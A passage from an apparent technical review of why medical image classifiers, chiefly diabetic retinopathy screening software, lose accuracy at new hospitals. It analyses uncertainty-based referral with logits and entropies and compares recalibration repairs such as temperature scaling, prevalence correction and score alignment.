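Every system found at least 95% of proliferative cases, much better than the worst result in the American comparison. The number of patients flagged varied more than threefold between systems, and differences in disease can't explain this because all the systems were tested on the same patients. Different thresholds are one likely cause. Six of the eight systems came with a second threshold, meant for more severe disease, that raised fewer false alarms but found fewer cases.

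Quality checks are another possible cause of unneeded referrals. Rudnicka and colleagues counted photographs as positive when the software could not assess them, so the false positives include refusals as well as wrong diagnoses. The results by age suggest that refusals contribute to the false positives. Among patients with no referable disease, Retmarker flagged 17% of those aged 30 to 44 and 40% of those aged 75 or over. DRISTi flagged 25% and 66%.

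Software can also accept photographs that it should refuse. The human graders marked about 5,600 visits, or 2.8%, as ungradable. The published rates imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these and MONA only about 36%. MONA's referral rate is therefore low partly because it cleared patients whose photographs trained graders could not read.

Remidio is the only one of the eight systems that meets England's standard for human graders, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. However, Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to decide which photographs a human grader should read, not which patients should go to hospital. A false positive would then mean that a grader reads a photograph unnecessarily, and even NEC, which flagged the most patients, would reduce the number of photographs to read by about a quarter. NEC would be a poor choice for a clinic that refers every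 flagged patient straight to a specialist, because only 17% of its positive results were correct.

### Differences between ethnic groups

The London patients were 39% South Asian, 32% White and 17% Black. Each system's sensitivity for the more serious grades of retinopathy typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. This is the best evidence so far that commercial retinal software can find serious disease equally well in different ethnic groups, at least within one screening programme.

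The results were less even for milder cases, which combine early retinopathy with damage to the central retina. These cases made up 76% of referable disease in the study, so they largely determine each system's overall sensitivity. EyeArt's was nearly the same for White, Black and South Asian patients, at 97.8%, 98.5% and 98.3%. DRISTi's was 91.0%, 83.9% and 86.4%.

False positive rates also differed between Black and White patients, and which group had the higher rate depended on the product. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 38% and 54%. A hospital therefore has to check which group would get more unneeded referrals from the product it plans to buy.

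Only eight of the 25 invited companies agreed to take part, and they may have been the ones that expected to do well. The human grades used as the reference also contain mistakes, especially for mild disease.

### Public clinics in northern India

Some products still fail badly in ordinary clinics. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues tested three commercial systems on 500 eyes of 250 patients in and around Chandigarh, using a low-cost camera without dilating the pupils. One system reported retinopathy in 446 eyes, or 89%, while the human grader found it in 133 of the 484 readable eyes, or 27%. A fourth system, which had FDA approval, was withdrawn from the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity.

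The researchers chose the system with the best overall accuracy, which had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%. After the company made changes, the researchers installed the system at a community health centre in Punjab and screened 343 patients. It detected 79% of eyes with referable retinopathy, with a specificity of 98%.

For any retinopathy, the paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. These can't be right, because the software reported the disease in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so its sensitivity was at most 66%. The counts fit if the two figures were swapped.

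Unlike Google's software, this system refused almost no images. The graders could not read the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes, including 21 with cataracts, but the software accepted 46 of the 50. A clinic that looked only at the refusal rate would have thought nearly all its photographs were readable. The software and the graders agreed more often on image quality during the study as the optometrist gained practice with the camera.

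The clinic referred 64 patients, and the researchers reached 28 of them by phone. Nine had followed the advice to see an ophthalmologist, but five of those had gone to facilities without eye services. Eleven of the others said they had been busy with the harvest. In a setting like this, a more sensitive model would do little good unless more referred patients reached treatment.

### A model that recognised none of 457 retinopathy cases

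A model published in October 2026 failed completely to recognise retinopathy in photographs from another source. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, trained it to sort retinal photographs into diabetic retinopathy, cataract, glaucoma and normal. "Quantum-inspired" describes how the model combines image features, and it runs on an ordinary computer. On test images from the same collection as its training images, the model identified all 165 retinopathy cases with no false alarms.

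The model was then tested on 3,907 photographs from elsewhere, including 457 from Messidor-2 that showed moderate or worse retinopathy. At first it recognised none of the 457. The highest probability of retinopathy it gave any of them was 0.17, which was too low for the model to choose that class. It chose the most probable of four classes, and when four probabilities add up to one, the highest is always at least 0.25.

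Abinash and Krishnamoorthy attribute the failure to differences in disease severity and colour. Advanced retinopathy with large, obvious lesions dominated the training images, so the model may not have learned to recognise the smaller signs of moderate disease. The outside photographs also had a different colour cast. To reduce it, the researchers applied colour constancy, which removes an overall tint. They also averaged the model's predictions over six versions of each photograph. With both steps, the model found 181 of the 457 cases (39.6% sensitivity) and raised about three false alarms among the 3,450 other photographs.

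The colour correction probably accounts for only part of the gain in sensitivity. The paper reports macro-F1, the average over the four classes of a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are right. With six-view averaging, macro-F1 was 0.715 without the correction and 0.719 with it. If the uncorrected model had still found no retinopathy, its other three classes would have had to average 0.95 to reach 0.715, but they averaged only 0.77 even after the correction. The averaging, or some other difference from the first test, must therefore have restored much of the sensitivity. The researchers chose the correction after seeing the failure, and they treat the uncorrected result as the main one.

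The severity problem may be larger than the test measured, because the outside photographs included no mild retinopathy, which looks more like a healthy eye than more advanced disease does. Removing a tint through colour correction can't teach a model to recognise lesions that were rare in its training data.

The effect on patients would depend on how a clinic used the model. The published specificity for the normal class implies that the model labelled only about 62 eyes with any of the three diseases as normal. It must therefore have labelled at least 214 of the 276 missed retinopathy cases as cataract or glaucoma. A clinic that referred every abnormal result would still have sent these patients to a specialist, though with the wrong diagnosis, while a clinic that used the model only to screen for retinopathy would have missed them.

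After the correction and averaging, the AUROC for retinopathy was 0.988, which suggests a lower threshold could recover many of the missed cases. But every retinopathy photograph in the outside test came from Messidor-2, and all the others came from a different collection, ODIR-5K, so the model could have separated the two groups partly by camera or colour. In a clinic, the same camera would photograph patients with and without retinopathy, so the AUROC could be much lower.

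## How to find the cause from entropies and logits

When the referral curve falls at a new site, the hospital can look for the cause by plotting the model's logits and entropies for labelled images and comparing the plots with those from the home site. The plots show whether all the logits have shifted, whether their scale has changed, whether one group of patients gets confident wrong answers, or whether the model no longer separates diseased patients from healthy ones.

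### Entropy ignores the sign of the logit

In a two-class model, predictive entropy depends only on how far the logit z is from zero:

H(z) = ln(1 + e^(−|z|)) + |z| / (1 + e^(|z|)).

The slope of this function is −z p(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. Entropy therefore rises as the logit increases towards zero and falls as it increases past zero. Uncertainty referral removes every case with a logit between −L and L, for some L, and keeps the cases below −L and above L.

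When Srivastava and colleagues referred half the Indian photographs, their ResNet-50 kept those with an entropy below 0.37 nats, which means logits beyond about ±2.0. At a 70% referral rate, the entropy limit was 0.24 nats, or logits of about ±2.7. Widening the range of referred logits by 0.7 on each side sent another fifth of the photographs to a clinician, and the AUROC of the rest fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

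The rule treats logits of +3 and −3 as equally trustworthy. That is reasonable at the home site if positive and negative predictions of the same strength are right equally often. At a new site, a healthy patient at −3 and another at +3 still have the same entropy, but the prediction at −3 is correct and the one at +3 is a false alarm. An entropy plot shows how confident the errors are, and a logit plot also shows whether they are false alarms or missed cases.

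### How to make the plots

The plots need the model's outputs and a reliable diagnosis for each image, from both sites.

1. Find the logit of each image. If the network has a separate output for each class, subtract the healthy output from the diseased one. If it runs several times with dropout, average the probabilities and convert the average to a logit.
2. Sort the predictions into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.
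3. Plot the entropies of the four groups separately.
4. Plot the logits of diseased and healthy patients separately, and mark zero, the limits of the referral band and the operating threshold.

Band and colleagues describe a healthy entropy plot as one in which correct predictions cluster near zero and wrong ones lie much higher. False positives and false negatives should also have similar entropy distributions. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives diseased patients an average logit of +5 and healthy patients an average of −5, with a standard deviation of 3.16 in each group. About 80% of its errors have an entropy above 0.325 nats, compared with 14% of its correct predictions, so a referral rule can catch most of the errors without sending on many correct predictions.

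Band and colleagues scaled their histograms so that correct and wrong predictions had the same total area. This makes the shapes easy to compare but hides how many errors there are, so a hospital should also plot the counts. They also drew a separate histogram for each grade of retinopathy. In their test on severe disease, these showed that the ordinary, rank-1 and mean-field networks gave low entropies to many of the severe and proliferative cases they missed. A single histogram for all patients could have hidden this, because those grades are rare.

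### Healthy eyes with very high logits in India

Srivastava and colleagues made these plots for a vision transformer they had trained with REMEDIS and dropout. On the American photographs, both missed cases and false alarms mostly had high entropy. On the Indian photographs, missed cases still mostly had high entropy, but many false alarms had low entropy.

The logit plot shows the reason for the difference. Most healthy Indian eyes correctly had negative logits, but the distribution had a long tail on the positive side. Most missed cases had logits just below zero, so the referral band included them early as it widened, while the false alarms in the tail stayed outside it.

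Some of the false alarms were more confident than the most confident true negatives. With a wide enough referral band, every healthy patient the model kept would therefore be a false alarm. This may be why Band and colleagues' ordinary network could have an accuracy of 85% but an AUROC close to chance after referring 70% of the Indian photographs.

Several of the other transformers and a ResNet-50 with dropout produced nearly the same plots, so the tail did not depend on one network. The tail could still come partly from the labels, if graders in the two countries separate mild from moderate disease differently. A hospital that finds such a tail should check which grades it contains and have a specialist regrade those images without seeing the model's prediction.

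### A simulation with two features

Srivastava and colleagues also built an artificial example, with two features per case, to show how a new site can distort uncertainty. Feature 1 separates the classes, with an average of 0 in class A and 5 in class B. Feature 2 separates the sites, with an average of 0 at the home site and 5 at the new one. Within each group, both features have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.4, so cases with a higher value of one tend to have a slightly higher value of the other.

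They fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 simulated home-site cases per class. A rule that knows the exact averages and variances at the home site would use the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_B − μ_A),

where Σ is the covariance matrix and μ_A and μ_B are the class averages. With equal numbers in the two classes, this gives

z = 5.95 × feature 1 − 2.38 × feature 2 − 14.88.

| | Average logit, class A | Average logit, class B |
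|---|---|---|
| Home site | −14.9 | +14.9 |
| New site | −26.8 | +3.0 |

Every logit at the new site is lower by 5 × 2.38 = 11.9. This makes predictions of class A look far more certain than they should, and predictions of class B look doubtful. A typical class B case has a logit of 3.0 and an entropy of 0.19 nats, while a case exactly halfway between the classes has a logit of −11.9 and an entropy below 0.0001 nats. The rule would therefore refer the typical case long before the ambiguous one.

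The rule uses feature 2 only because it reduces errors at the home site. The two features vary together within each class, so subtracting some of feature 2 removes noise from feature 1 and cuts the home-site error rate from 0.6% to 0.3%. At the new site, the same subtraction makes the rule misclassify 29% of class B, while a rule that used only feature 1 would still have an error rate of 0.6%. Developers can miss a model's dependence on a difference between cameras because the dependence improves results at the home site.

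If class B is the disease, referring only the cases the model labels positive misses 29% of class B at the new site. Referring cases with entropy above 0.325 nats sends on about 1% of cases at the original hospital. At the new site, the same cut-off refers 27% of class B and almost none of class A. It still misses 17% of class B, which the model labels as class A with entropy below the cut-off.

However, the example does not reproduce the falling curves. If clinicians read the most uncertain half of the new site's cases, they see nearly all of class B, and accuracy on the rest rises from 85% to 99.95%. The AUROC is above 0.999 before any referral, because subtracting 11.9 from every logit leaves their order unchanged. The simulation shows how one class can look falsely certain, but some other effect must also be present in the retinal data to make the curves fall.

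### Four patterns and their effects on referral

The table shows results for the earlier model, with average logits of +5 and −5, on 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients. The model flags every patient with a logit above zero. The last three columns show the errors among the cases not referred when the entropy cut-off is 0.325 nats, which refers cases with logits between −2.2 and 2.2.

| Scores at the new site | AUROC | Missed | False alarms | Referred as uncertain | Confident misses | Confident false alarms |
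|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at home | 0.987 | 57 | 57 | 353 | 11 | 11 |
| All logits fall by 4 | 0.987 | 376 | 2 | 508 | 156 | 0 |
| All logits double | 0.987 | 57 | 57 | 164 | 27 | 27 |
| All logits halve | 0.987 | 57 | 57 | 847 | 1 | 1 |
| A tenth of healthy patients score like diseased ones | 0.939 | 57 | 146 | 353 | 11 | 91 |
| Averages shrink to +2 and −2, same spread | 0.814 | 264 | 264 | 866 | 92 | 92 |

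**Moved scores.** When all logits fall, positive referral misses more patients with the disease, and when they all rise, it raises more false alarms. Uncertainty referral catches some of the new errors, but it sends clinicians mostly patients from one class. In the table, 492 of the 508 uncertain patients have the disease.

A chest X-ray model in Thailand may be a real case. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a test on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. The mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but at the locked threshold sensitivity was 82% and specificity 96%. The paper attributes this to the position of the threshold, not to poorer separation of the classes. The high AUROC supports that explanation, but it cannot show whether the scores shifted, stretched or shrank.

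**Stretched or shrunken scores.** Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes how confident each prediction is but not which class it favors. It also changes positive referral unless the threshold is zero. With a threshold of −3, which a screening clinic might choose for high sensitivity, halving the logits would raise false alarms from 264 to 624 per 1,000 healthy patients.

A fixed entropy cut-off refers too few cases when the logits stretch and too many when they shrink. A rule that refers a fixed share of cases still refers the same ones, because the order of the entropies stays the same. This is one reason Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling a model's scores does little to improve selective prediction. Adding a constant to every logit, however, keeps their order but changes which are closest to zero, and so which cases the rule refers.

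**A confident wrong tail.** The model is as good as before for most patients but confidently wrong about a few. Positive referral sends on too many healthy patients if the tail consists of false alarms, and misses disease if it consists of diseased patients with negative logits. Uncertainty referral barely helps. In the table, it sends on exactly as many patients as at the home hospital but leaves 91 false alarms instead of 11, so a clinic that monitored only the number of uncertain cases would miss the problem.

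The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on satellite images, tested 15 pretrained networks on corrupted images and counted the confident errors in which the network's internal representation had moved far from that of the clean image. These errors made up 9.9% of test samples on average. As the corruption became more severe, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero, and for the most overconfident networks, withholding them reduced accuracy.

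**Overlapping classes.** If diseased and healthy patients get similar scores, no threshold works well. Positive referral produces many false positives and false negatives, and uncertainty referral sends on a large share of patients. The referral curve can still rise, but it starts low.

Overlap can occur even when a model's probabilities are accurate. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) trained models for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration in *Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of more than 242,000 retinal photographs that shares its short title with the satellite paper. For diabetic retinopathy, a general-purpose vision transformer had a calibration error of only 0.045, but its AUROC was 0.79. No uncertainty method on any of the three models could keep more than 6% of the retinopathy cases with an error rate of 5% among those kept. For glaucoma, where the AUROC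 was about 0.9, the best method kept 61%. The test photographs came from the same public collections as the training ones, so a new hospital does not explain these results.

### How to tell the patterns apart

The average and spread of the logits within each class distinguish most of the patterns. If the scores have moved, both averages change by the same amount. If they have stretched, the averages and spreads grow by the same factor. If there is a confident wrong tail, the middle of each distribution hardly changes, but the top few percent of logits for healthy patients, or the bottom few percent for diseased ones, are far on the wrong side. If the classes overlap, the averages are closer together relative to the spread.

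Looking at each class separately matters because a change in prevalence can look like a shift in the scores. If disease is rarer at the new site, the histogram of all patients shifts left even if every patient would get the same score at either site. The histograms for the separate classes stay in place, and only their heights change.

Entropies can also mislead when the diagnoses are unknown. In the table, the model refers 847 patients when its logits are halved and 866 when the classes overlap, but it makes 2 confident errors with halved logits and 184 with overlapping classes. Only labelled cases can show which of the two has happened.

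Calibration alone has a similar blind spot. A hospital can fit a line to its labelled cases:

log-odds of disease = a + b × logit.

At the home site, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Lowering every logit by 4 raises a to 4 and leaves b at 1. Doubling the logits lowers b to 0.5, and overlapping classes lower it to 0.4, so both models look almost equally overconfident on a calibration plot. Their AUROCs differ, at 0.987 for the doubled logits and 0.814 for the overlap. With overlapping classes, a straight line also fits the high-logit tail badly, because the share of patients who have the disease levels off at about 91%, however high the logit.

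A tail is easy to miss in a small sample. Among 50 healthy patients, a 10% tail is five people, and a tail of missed disease would be even harder to see at a clinic with only 24 diseased patients. Adding cases from the archive helps, and they don't have to match the clinic's true prevalence because the plots treat each class separately.

A site can show more than one pattern. In Vietnam, Nazim-E-Alam's pneumonia model had a lower AUROC than at home because the scores of sick and healthy patients overlapped more. The model still ranked patients better than chance, yet it flagged none of the sick ones, so the locked threshold must also have been far above their scores.

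### Why a tail alone does not make the curve fall

A tail of confident wrong predictions fits the Indian data best, but by itself it would only flatten the referral curve. The next table uses the same example model to show three ways the new site's scores could differ.

| Scores at the new site | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
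| A tenth of healthy patients score like diseased ones | 0.94 | 0.95 | 90% | 95% |
| All logits rise by 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.82 | 87% | 92% |

Neither change alone lowers the AUROC of the retained cases. When both occur, correct negative predictions lie closer to zero than positive ones, so the referral band removes them first as it widens. At a 70% referral rate, more than a third of the remaining healthy patients are false alarms from the tail. Accuracy still improves because most of the remaining patients are diseased.

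The AUROC of Srivastava and colleagues' ResNet-50 in India fell by the same amount at this referral rate. This fits their observation that the most confident false alarms were more confident than any true negative, which they call an imbalance of uncertainty between the classes, but it doesn't prove that the Indian scores had moved by any particular amount. In all their models, a higher score still meant a higher chance of disease. The error was treating scores equally far above and below zero as equally confident.

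### Why dropout can miss confident errors

Monte Carlo dropout raises the entropy when its runs disagree, but every run may make the same confident error. Suppose five runs on a healthy eye give disease probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. Their average is 0.982, which has an entropy of 0.090 nats, and less than 0.002 nats of that comes from disagreement. All five runs use the same trained weights, apart from those switched off. If the network has learned to mistake some feature of the Indian photographs for disease, most runs will probably repeat the mistake.

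*SECURE-AI* (2026) found this in a model that detects coughs in sound recordings. Over 20 dropout runs, the average entropy was 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones, whereas referral works only if wrong predictions have higher entropy. On one collection, keeping only the most confident half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, because the model repeated the same false positives across runs.

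A simpler experiment shows that dropout uncertainty does not necessarily respond to unfamiliar data at all. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a wavy curve to points with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, gave higher uncertainty inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the uncertainty from dropout stayed nearly constant. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did increase in the gap, because the networks' predictions differed most where they had no data.

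Curve fitting is far simpler than classifying medical images, and the remedy that worked there did not work on the Indian photographs. Band and colleagues combined three separately trained dropout networks, but the AUROC still fell to 0.623 when 70% of cases were referred. Separate training helps only if the networks learn different things, and networks trained on the same American photographs may all learn the same misleading feature.

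It also matters where in the network dropout acts. Jebeli and colleagues ran their retinal models 50 times per image with dropout, which changed the AUROC for diabetic retinopathy by at most 0.001 and hardly affected calibration. They had frozen the pretrained network and trained only a small last layer, with a dropout rate of 10%, so every run started from the same description of the image. Their ensembles had the same limitation because the five members differed only in their last layers. Ranking cases by how much the five disagreed gave a worse risk-coverage area than ranking them by a single model's highest class probability in all nine combinations of disease and model. Disagreement is also the wrong measure for an ambiguous image, because it is zero when all five members output 0.5.

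Dropout sometimes finds confident errors. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) applied it to a chest X-ray classifier for eight findings, trained on 137,593 images, and reports that the uncertainty flagged predictions that were confident but prone to error. A hospital can test this on its own images by plotting the disagreement between dropout runs separately for confident predictions that were right and those that were wrong. If the two distributions look the same, more runs will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't help find the errors.

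### Did pretraining separate the two countries?

The plots show which pattern is present but not why the model produces it. Srivastava and colleagues suspected that the cause was REMEDIS's contrastive pretraining, which can separate the two countries' photographs by contrast and resolution.

To test this, they reduced the network's features for each photograph to the two main directions of variation. After contrastive pretraining, photographs from the two countries were further apart along these directions than photographs of healthy and diseased eyes. They also measured the separation in two ways.

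| | Before contrastive pretraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a simple classifier at telling the countries apart | 63% | 74% |
| Average distance between countries, divided by average distance within them | 1.06 | 1.19 |

Contrastive pretraining clearly increased the separation, but other results suggest it was not the main cause of the referral failure. A transformer without this pretraining also failed. Its area under the AUROC referral curve in India was 0.868, compared with 0.951 with no referral. The model with contrastive pretraining did worse, at 0.827. Two models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of an image, instead of comparing images, also failed, at 0.858 and 0.879. Contrastive pretraining may have made the failure worse, but it was not necessary for it.

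Srivastava and colleagues also trained a model on the contrastive task and the diagnosis at the same time. It still failed on the Indian photographs but largely avoided the failure on chest X-rays. Models trained on the same objective can therefore succeed or fail, depending on the images and the order of training.

Separation alone does not cause harm, either. In the simulation, the sites are five standard deviations apart on feature 2, but the damage occurs because the rule gives that feature a weight of −2.38. If the covariance were zero, the weight would be zero, and the rule would work equally well at both sites, however easily a classifier could tell them apart.

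A hospital that finds no gap between its own images and the training images can't conclude that the model will work. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) describes valid but unfamiliar skin photographs that a model misclassifies. Outlier tests miss these photographs because the model's internal descriptions of them look ordinary.

Changing the separation and measuring how the logits respond gives better evidence for a link. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a network to ignore features that distinguish the countries, the tail of high logits among healthy Indian eyes shortened and the referral failure disappeared. This supports their explanation, though the new training changed more than the separation. A narrower test would change only the contrast and resolution of some home-site photographs to match the new camera, then check whether the logits of healthy eyes rise.

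## Repairs that leave the model unchanged

A hospital that finds a referral failure often cannot retrain the model, because the manufacturer controls it or the hospital has too few labelled images. The hospital may still be able to adjust the model's scores, the operating threshold or the rule for uncertain cases. The table shows what each repair needs from the new site and what it changes in a two-class model. Every row except the first is for a hospital that keeps the same probability threshold.

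| Repair | Needed from the new site | Changes positive referral? | Changes the order of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Labelled cases | Yes | No |
| Temperature scaling | Labelled cases | Only if the threshold is not 50% | No |
| Platt recalibration | Labelled cases | Yes | Yes |
| Prevalence correction | Known prevalence | Yes | Yes |
| Score alignment | Unlabelled cases, similar prevalence | Yes | Yes |
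| Split referral | Unlabelled cases | No | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled cases | No | No |
| Detector of unfamiliar images | Sometimes unlabelled images | No | Adds a second reason to refer |

### What a change to the logits can do

Several of these repairs replace each logit z with

new logit = a × z + b, where a is positive.

This keeps the logits in the same order, so the AUROC over all cases stays the same whatever a and b are. The order of uncertainty can change, because entropy depends on a logit's distance from zero. Suppose two patients have logits of −2 and +3. The first is more uncertain, with an entropy of 0.365 nats against 0.191. Dividing both logits by 2 gives −1 and +1.5, and the first patient is still more uncertain. Subtracting 2 from the original logits gives −4 and +1, with entropies of 0.090 and 0.582 nats, so the second patient now goes to a clinician first.

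If a repair multiplies each logit by a and then adds b, an entropy rule that refers cases with new logits between −L and L refers those with original logits between (−L − b)/a and (L − b)/a. Multiplying by a changes the width of this referral band, and adding b moves its centre. Moving the centre changes which cases the model keeps at a given referral rate, so the AUROC of the retained cases can rise even though the AUROC of all cases cannot.

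### A new threshold

The simplest repair for positive referral is to choose a new operating threshold using local cases. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show why a hospital may need one. They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, set a threshold for each finding there, and tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. One network's sensitivity for pulmonary oedema was 42.4% at the home site but 0.8% (1 of 121 cases) at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema there was still 0.83. The other network found no oedema at Stanford, but its sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Each finding needs its own new threshold, because lowering every threshold by the same amount would not have fixed both.

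To reach 90% sensitivity, the hospital sorts its diseased cases by logit and sets the threshold so that 90% of them lie at or above it. A small sample makes this unreliable. If the hospital uses 20 diseased cases and 18 lie at or above the threshold, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. With 100 diseased cases, the range is 82% to 94%. At the Lodi clinic's prevalence of 2.4%, finding 20 diseased patients would require diagnosing about 830 people.

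Changing the threshold does not move the uncertainty band, which stays around a probability of 0.5. If the hospital also subtracts the threshold's logit from every score, the band moves to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, patients with probabilities of 0.029 and 0.031 would then count as the most uncertain instead of as confident.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T. Developers choose T by minimising the log loss on labelled cases held out of training, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes. The model becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1.

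Temperature scaling often works well on data similar to the data used to fit it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* cites an earlier study of cervical cell images by the same group, in which temperature scaling cut calibration error by 85% to 95% without changing how well the models separated the classes.

A temperature fitted at the home site may not help elsewhere. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert to detect pneumothorax and pleural effusion. They fitted a temperature for each network and finding on 202 home-site X-rays, then applied it to MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82, so they made the predictions more confident. On the Boston X-rays, calibration error changed by at most 0.006. The average confidence of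 wrong predictions rose for both networks on both findings, for example from 0.721 to 0.764 for one network's errors on effusion.

The rise in confidence is partly arithmetic, because any T below 1 makes every prediction more confident without changing which ones are wrong. The more informative result is that the adjustment did not clearly improve calibration. It would also make a fixed entropy cut-off refer fewer cases. If a hospital refers X-rays with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the same rule with T = 0.746 would refer only those with original probabilities between about 0.16 and 0.84.

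Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by uncertainty if the system averages several networks. Suppose two networks give an image logits of 4 and −3. Their average probability of disease is 0.51, so the combined model predicts disease. If the first network has a temperature of 4 and the second a temperature of 1, the logits become 1 and −3, the average falls to 0.39, and the combined model predicts no disease. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by entropy even for a single network.

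Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Role of calibration in uncertainty-based referral for deep learning*, tested several networks and uncertainty measures on diabetic retinopathy and found that referral worked better when the model was well calibrated. Recalibrating a network after training also helped referral pick out the hard cases. At a fixed referral rate, however, temperature scaling cannot provide this benefit for a single run of a two-class network. A hospital that wants the benefit needs a recalibration that moves the centre of the band or changes how repeated runs combine.

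### Platt recalibration and prevalence correction

Platt recalibration fits both a and b to local diagnoses. It can correct scores that have shifted, stretched or shrunk, but it needs enough diseased and healthy cases to estimate both values. With 163 labels, it restored the pneumonia model's sensitivity in Bangladesh, but specificity varied widely between samples of labels.

If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can calculate b without labelling any images. If diseased and healthy images look the same at both sites, Bayes' rule gives the same correction for every logit:

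b = ln[π_new / (1 − π_new)] − ln[π_home / (1 − π_home)],

where π is the prevalence. For a move from 50% to 5%, as in the earlier chest X-ray example, b is −2.94.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested a version of this on 30 medical image tasks. They started with test sets that had equal numbers in each class and made them steadily more unequal, up to ten to one. A temperature alone could not correct the probabilities, because the change in prevalence adds a constant to the logits. They therefore fitted a temperature and a constant together on home-site data, weighting each class by its expected prevalence at the new site divided by its prevalence at home. This kept calibration error close to zero, even when the estimated prevalences were slightly wrong. Errors in the models' decisions, all counted equally, fell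 by 25% on average compared with no recalibration.

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment isolated the effect of prevalence from changes in cameras or patients. In real hospitals, prevalence rarely changes alone. Developers also seldom make the correction. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 papers using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

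Prevalence correction can be dangerous in screening if the clinic keeps a probability threshold of 50%. After the move from 50% to 5% prevalence, the model would flag only patients whose original probability was above 95%. That reduces the total number of errors but misses more disease. With calibrated probabilities, the clinic can instead calculate a threshold from the harm of each error:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

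If a missed case is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. In this example, a corrected probability of 5% corresponds to an original probability of 50%, so the clinic would flag the same patients as before.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead uses a labelled pilot sample from the new site, choosing the constant b so that the average corrected probability equals the share of pilot patients with the disease. If a new camera has also added a constant to every logit, this method corrects both changes, unlike the formula above. The labels are needed only to estimate the overall prevalence, so a hospital with a reliable figure from elsewhere could use unlabelled images.

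### Aligning scores without labels

A hospital that replaces a scanner may have hundreds of new images within days but no confirmed diagnoses for months. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed a repair for this situation, which they call unsupervised prediction alignment. It replaces each new score with the home-site score of the same rank:

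1. Sort the scores from a set of home-site cases and from a set of new-site cases.
2. Match the two sets by percentile. If the 80th percentile is 0.6 at the new site and 0.3 at home, a new score of 0.6 becomes 0.3.
3. Fill in the values between the matched points with straight lines, and apply the result to later cases.

Researchers trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms, set its threshold on one manufacturer's scanner, and tested it on three others. On a scanner used in Hungary, alignment raised sensitivity plus specificity minus one from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, this sum hardly changed (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640), but alignment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. That would matter to a clinic that had planned its staffing around a certain number of false alarms.

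About 250 cases from the new scanner, with four images each, were enough to fit the alignment. In simulations, the researchers refitted it every week for each scanner separately, using the previous two weeks of cases. After they sharpened the images to imitate a software update, the refitting quickly restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity.

Alignment keeps the scores in order, so it can't improve the AUROC. It also depends on similar prevalence at both sites, because it forces the model to flag the same share of patients at the new site as at the home site. In the earlier example, 240 of every 1,000 patients have the disease and the model flags 285. If the model moves to a clinic where only 24 in 1,000 have the disease, alignment will still make it flag 285, at least 261 of them wrongly. Without alignment, it would flag about 119. Conversely, an aligned model that flags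 119 patients at home would still flag 119 at a clinic where 240 have the disease, and miss at least 121.

If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the home-site cases to match that prevalence before aligning. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of the change is unclear. They also note that a manufacturer would have to agree automatic changes with regulators, because these changes alter how an authorised device behaves.

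### Split referral

Split referral fixes the failure in which uncertainty referral removes mainly one kind of prediction. Srivastava and colleagues apply it to a batch of predictions from the new site:

1. Separate the predicted-healthy cases (negative logits) from the predicted-diseased cases (positive logits).
2. Rank each group by entropy.
3. Refer the same share of each group, starting with the most uncertain.

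If the model predicts that 900 cases are healthy and 100 are diseased, a 20% referral rate means referring 180 of the first group and 20 of the second. The referral band can now extend further on one side of zero than on the other. The method needs no diagnoses and does not change the model's probabilities or calibration.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 cases and errors are spread evenly within each of these groups.

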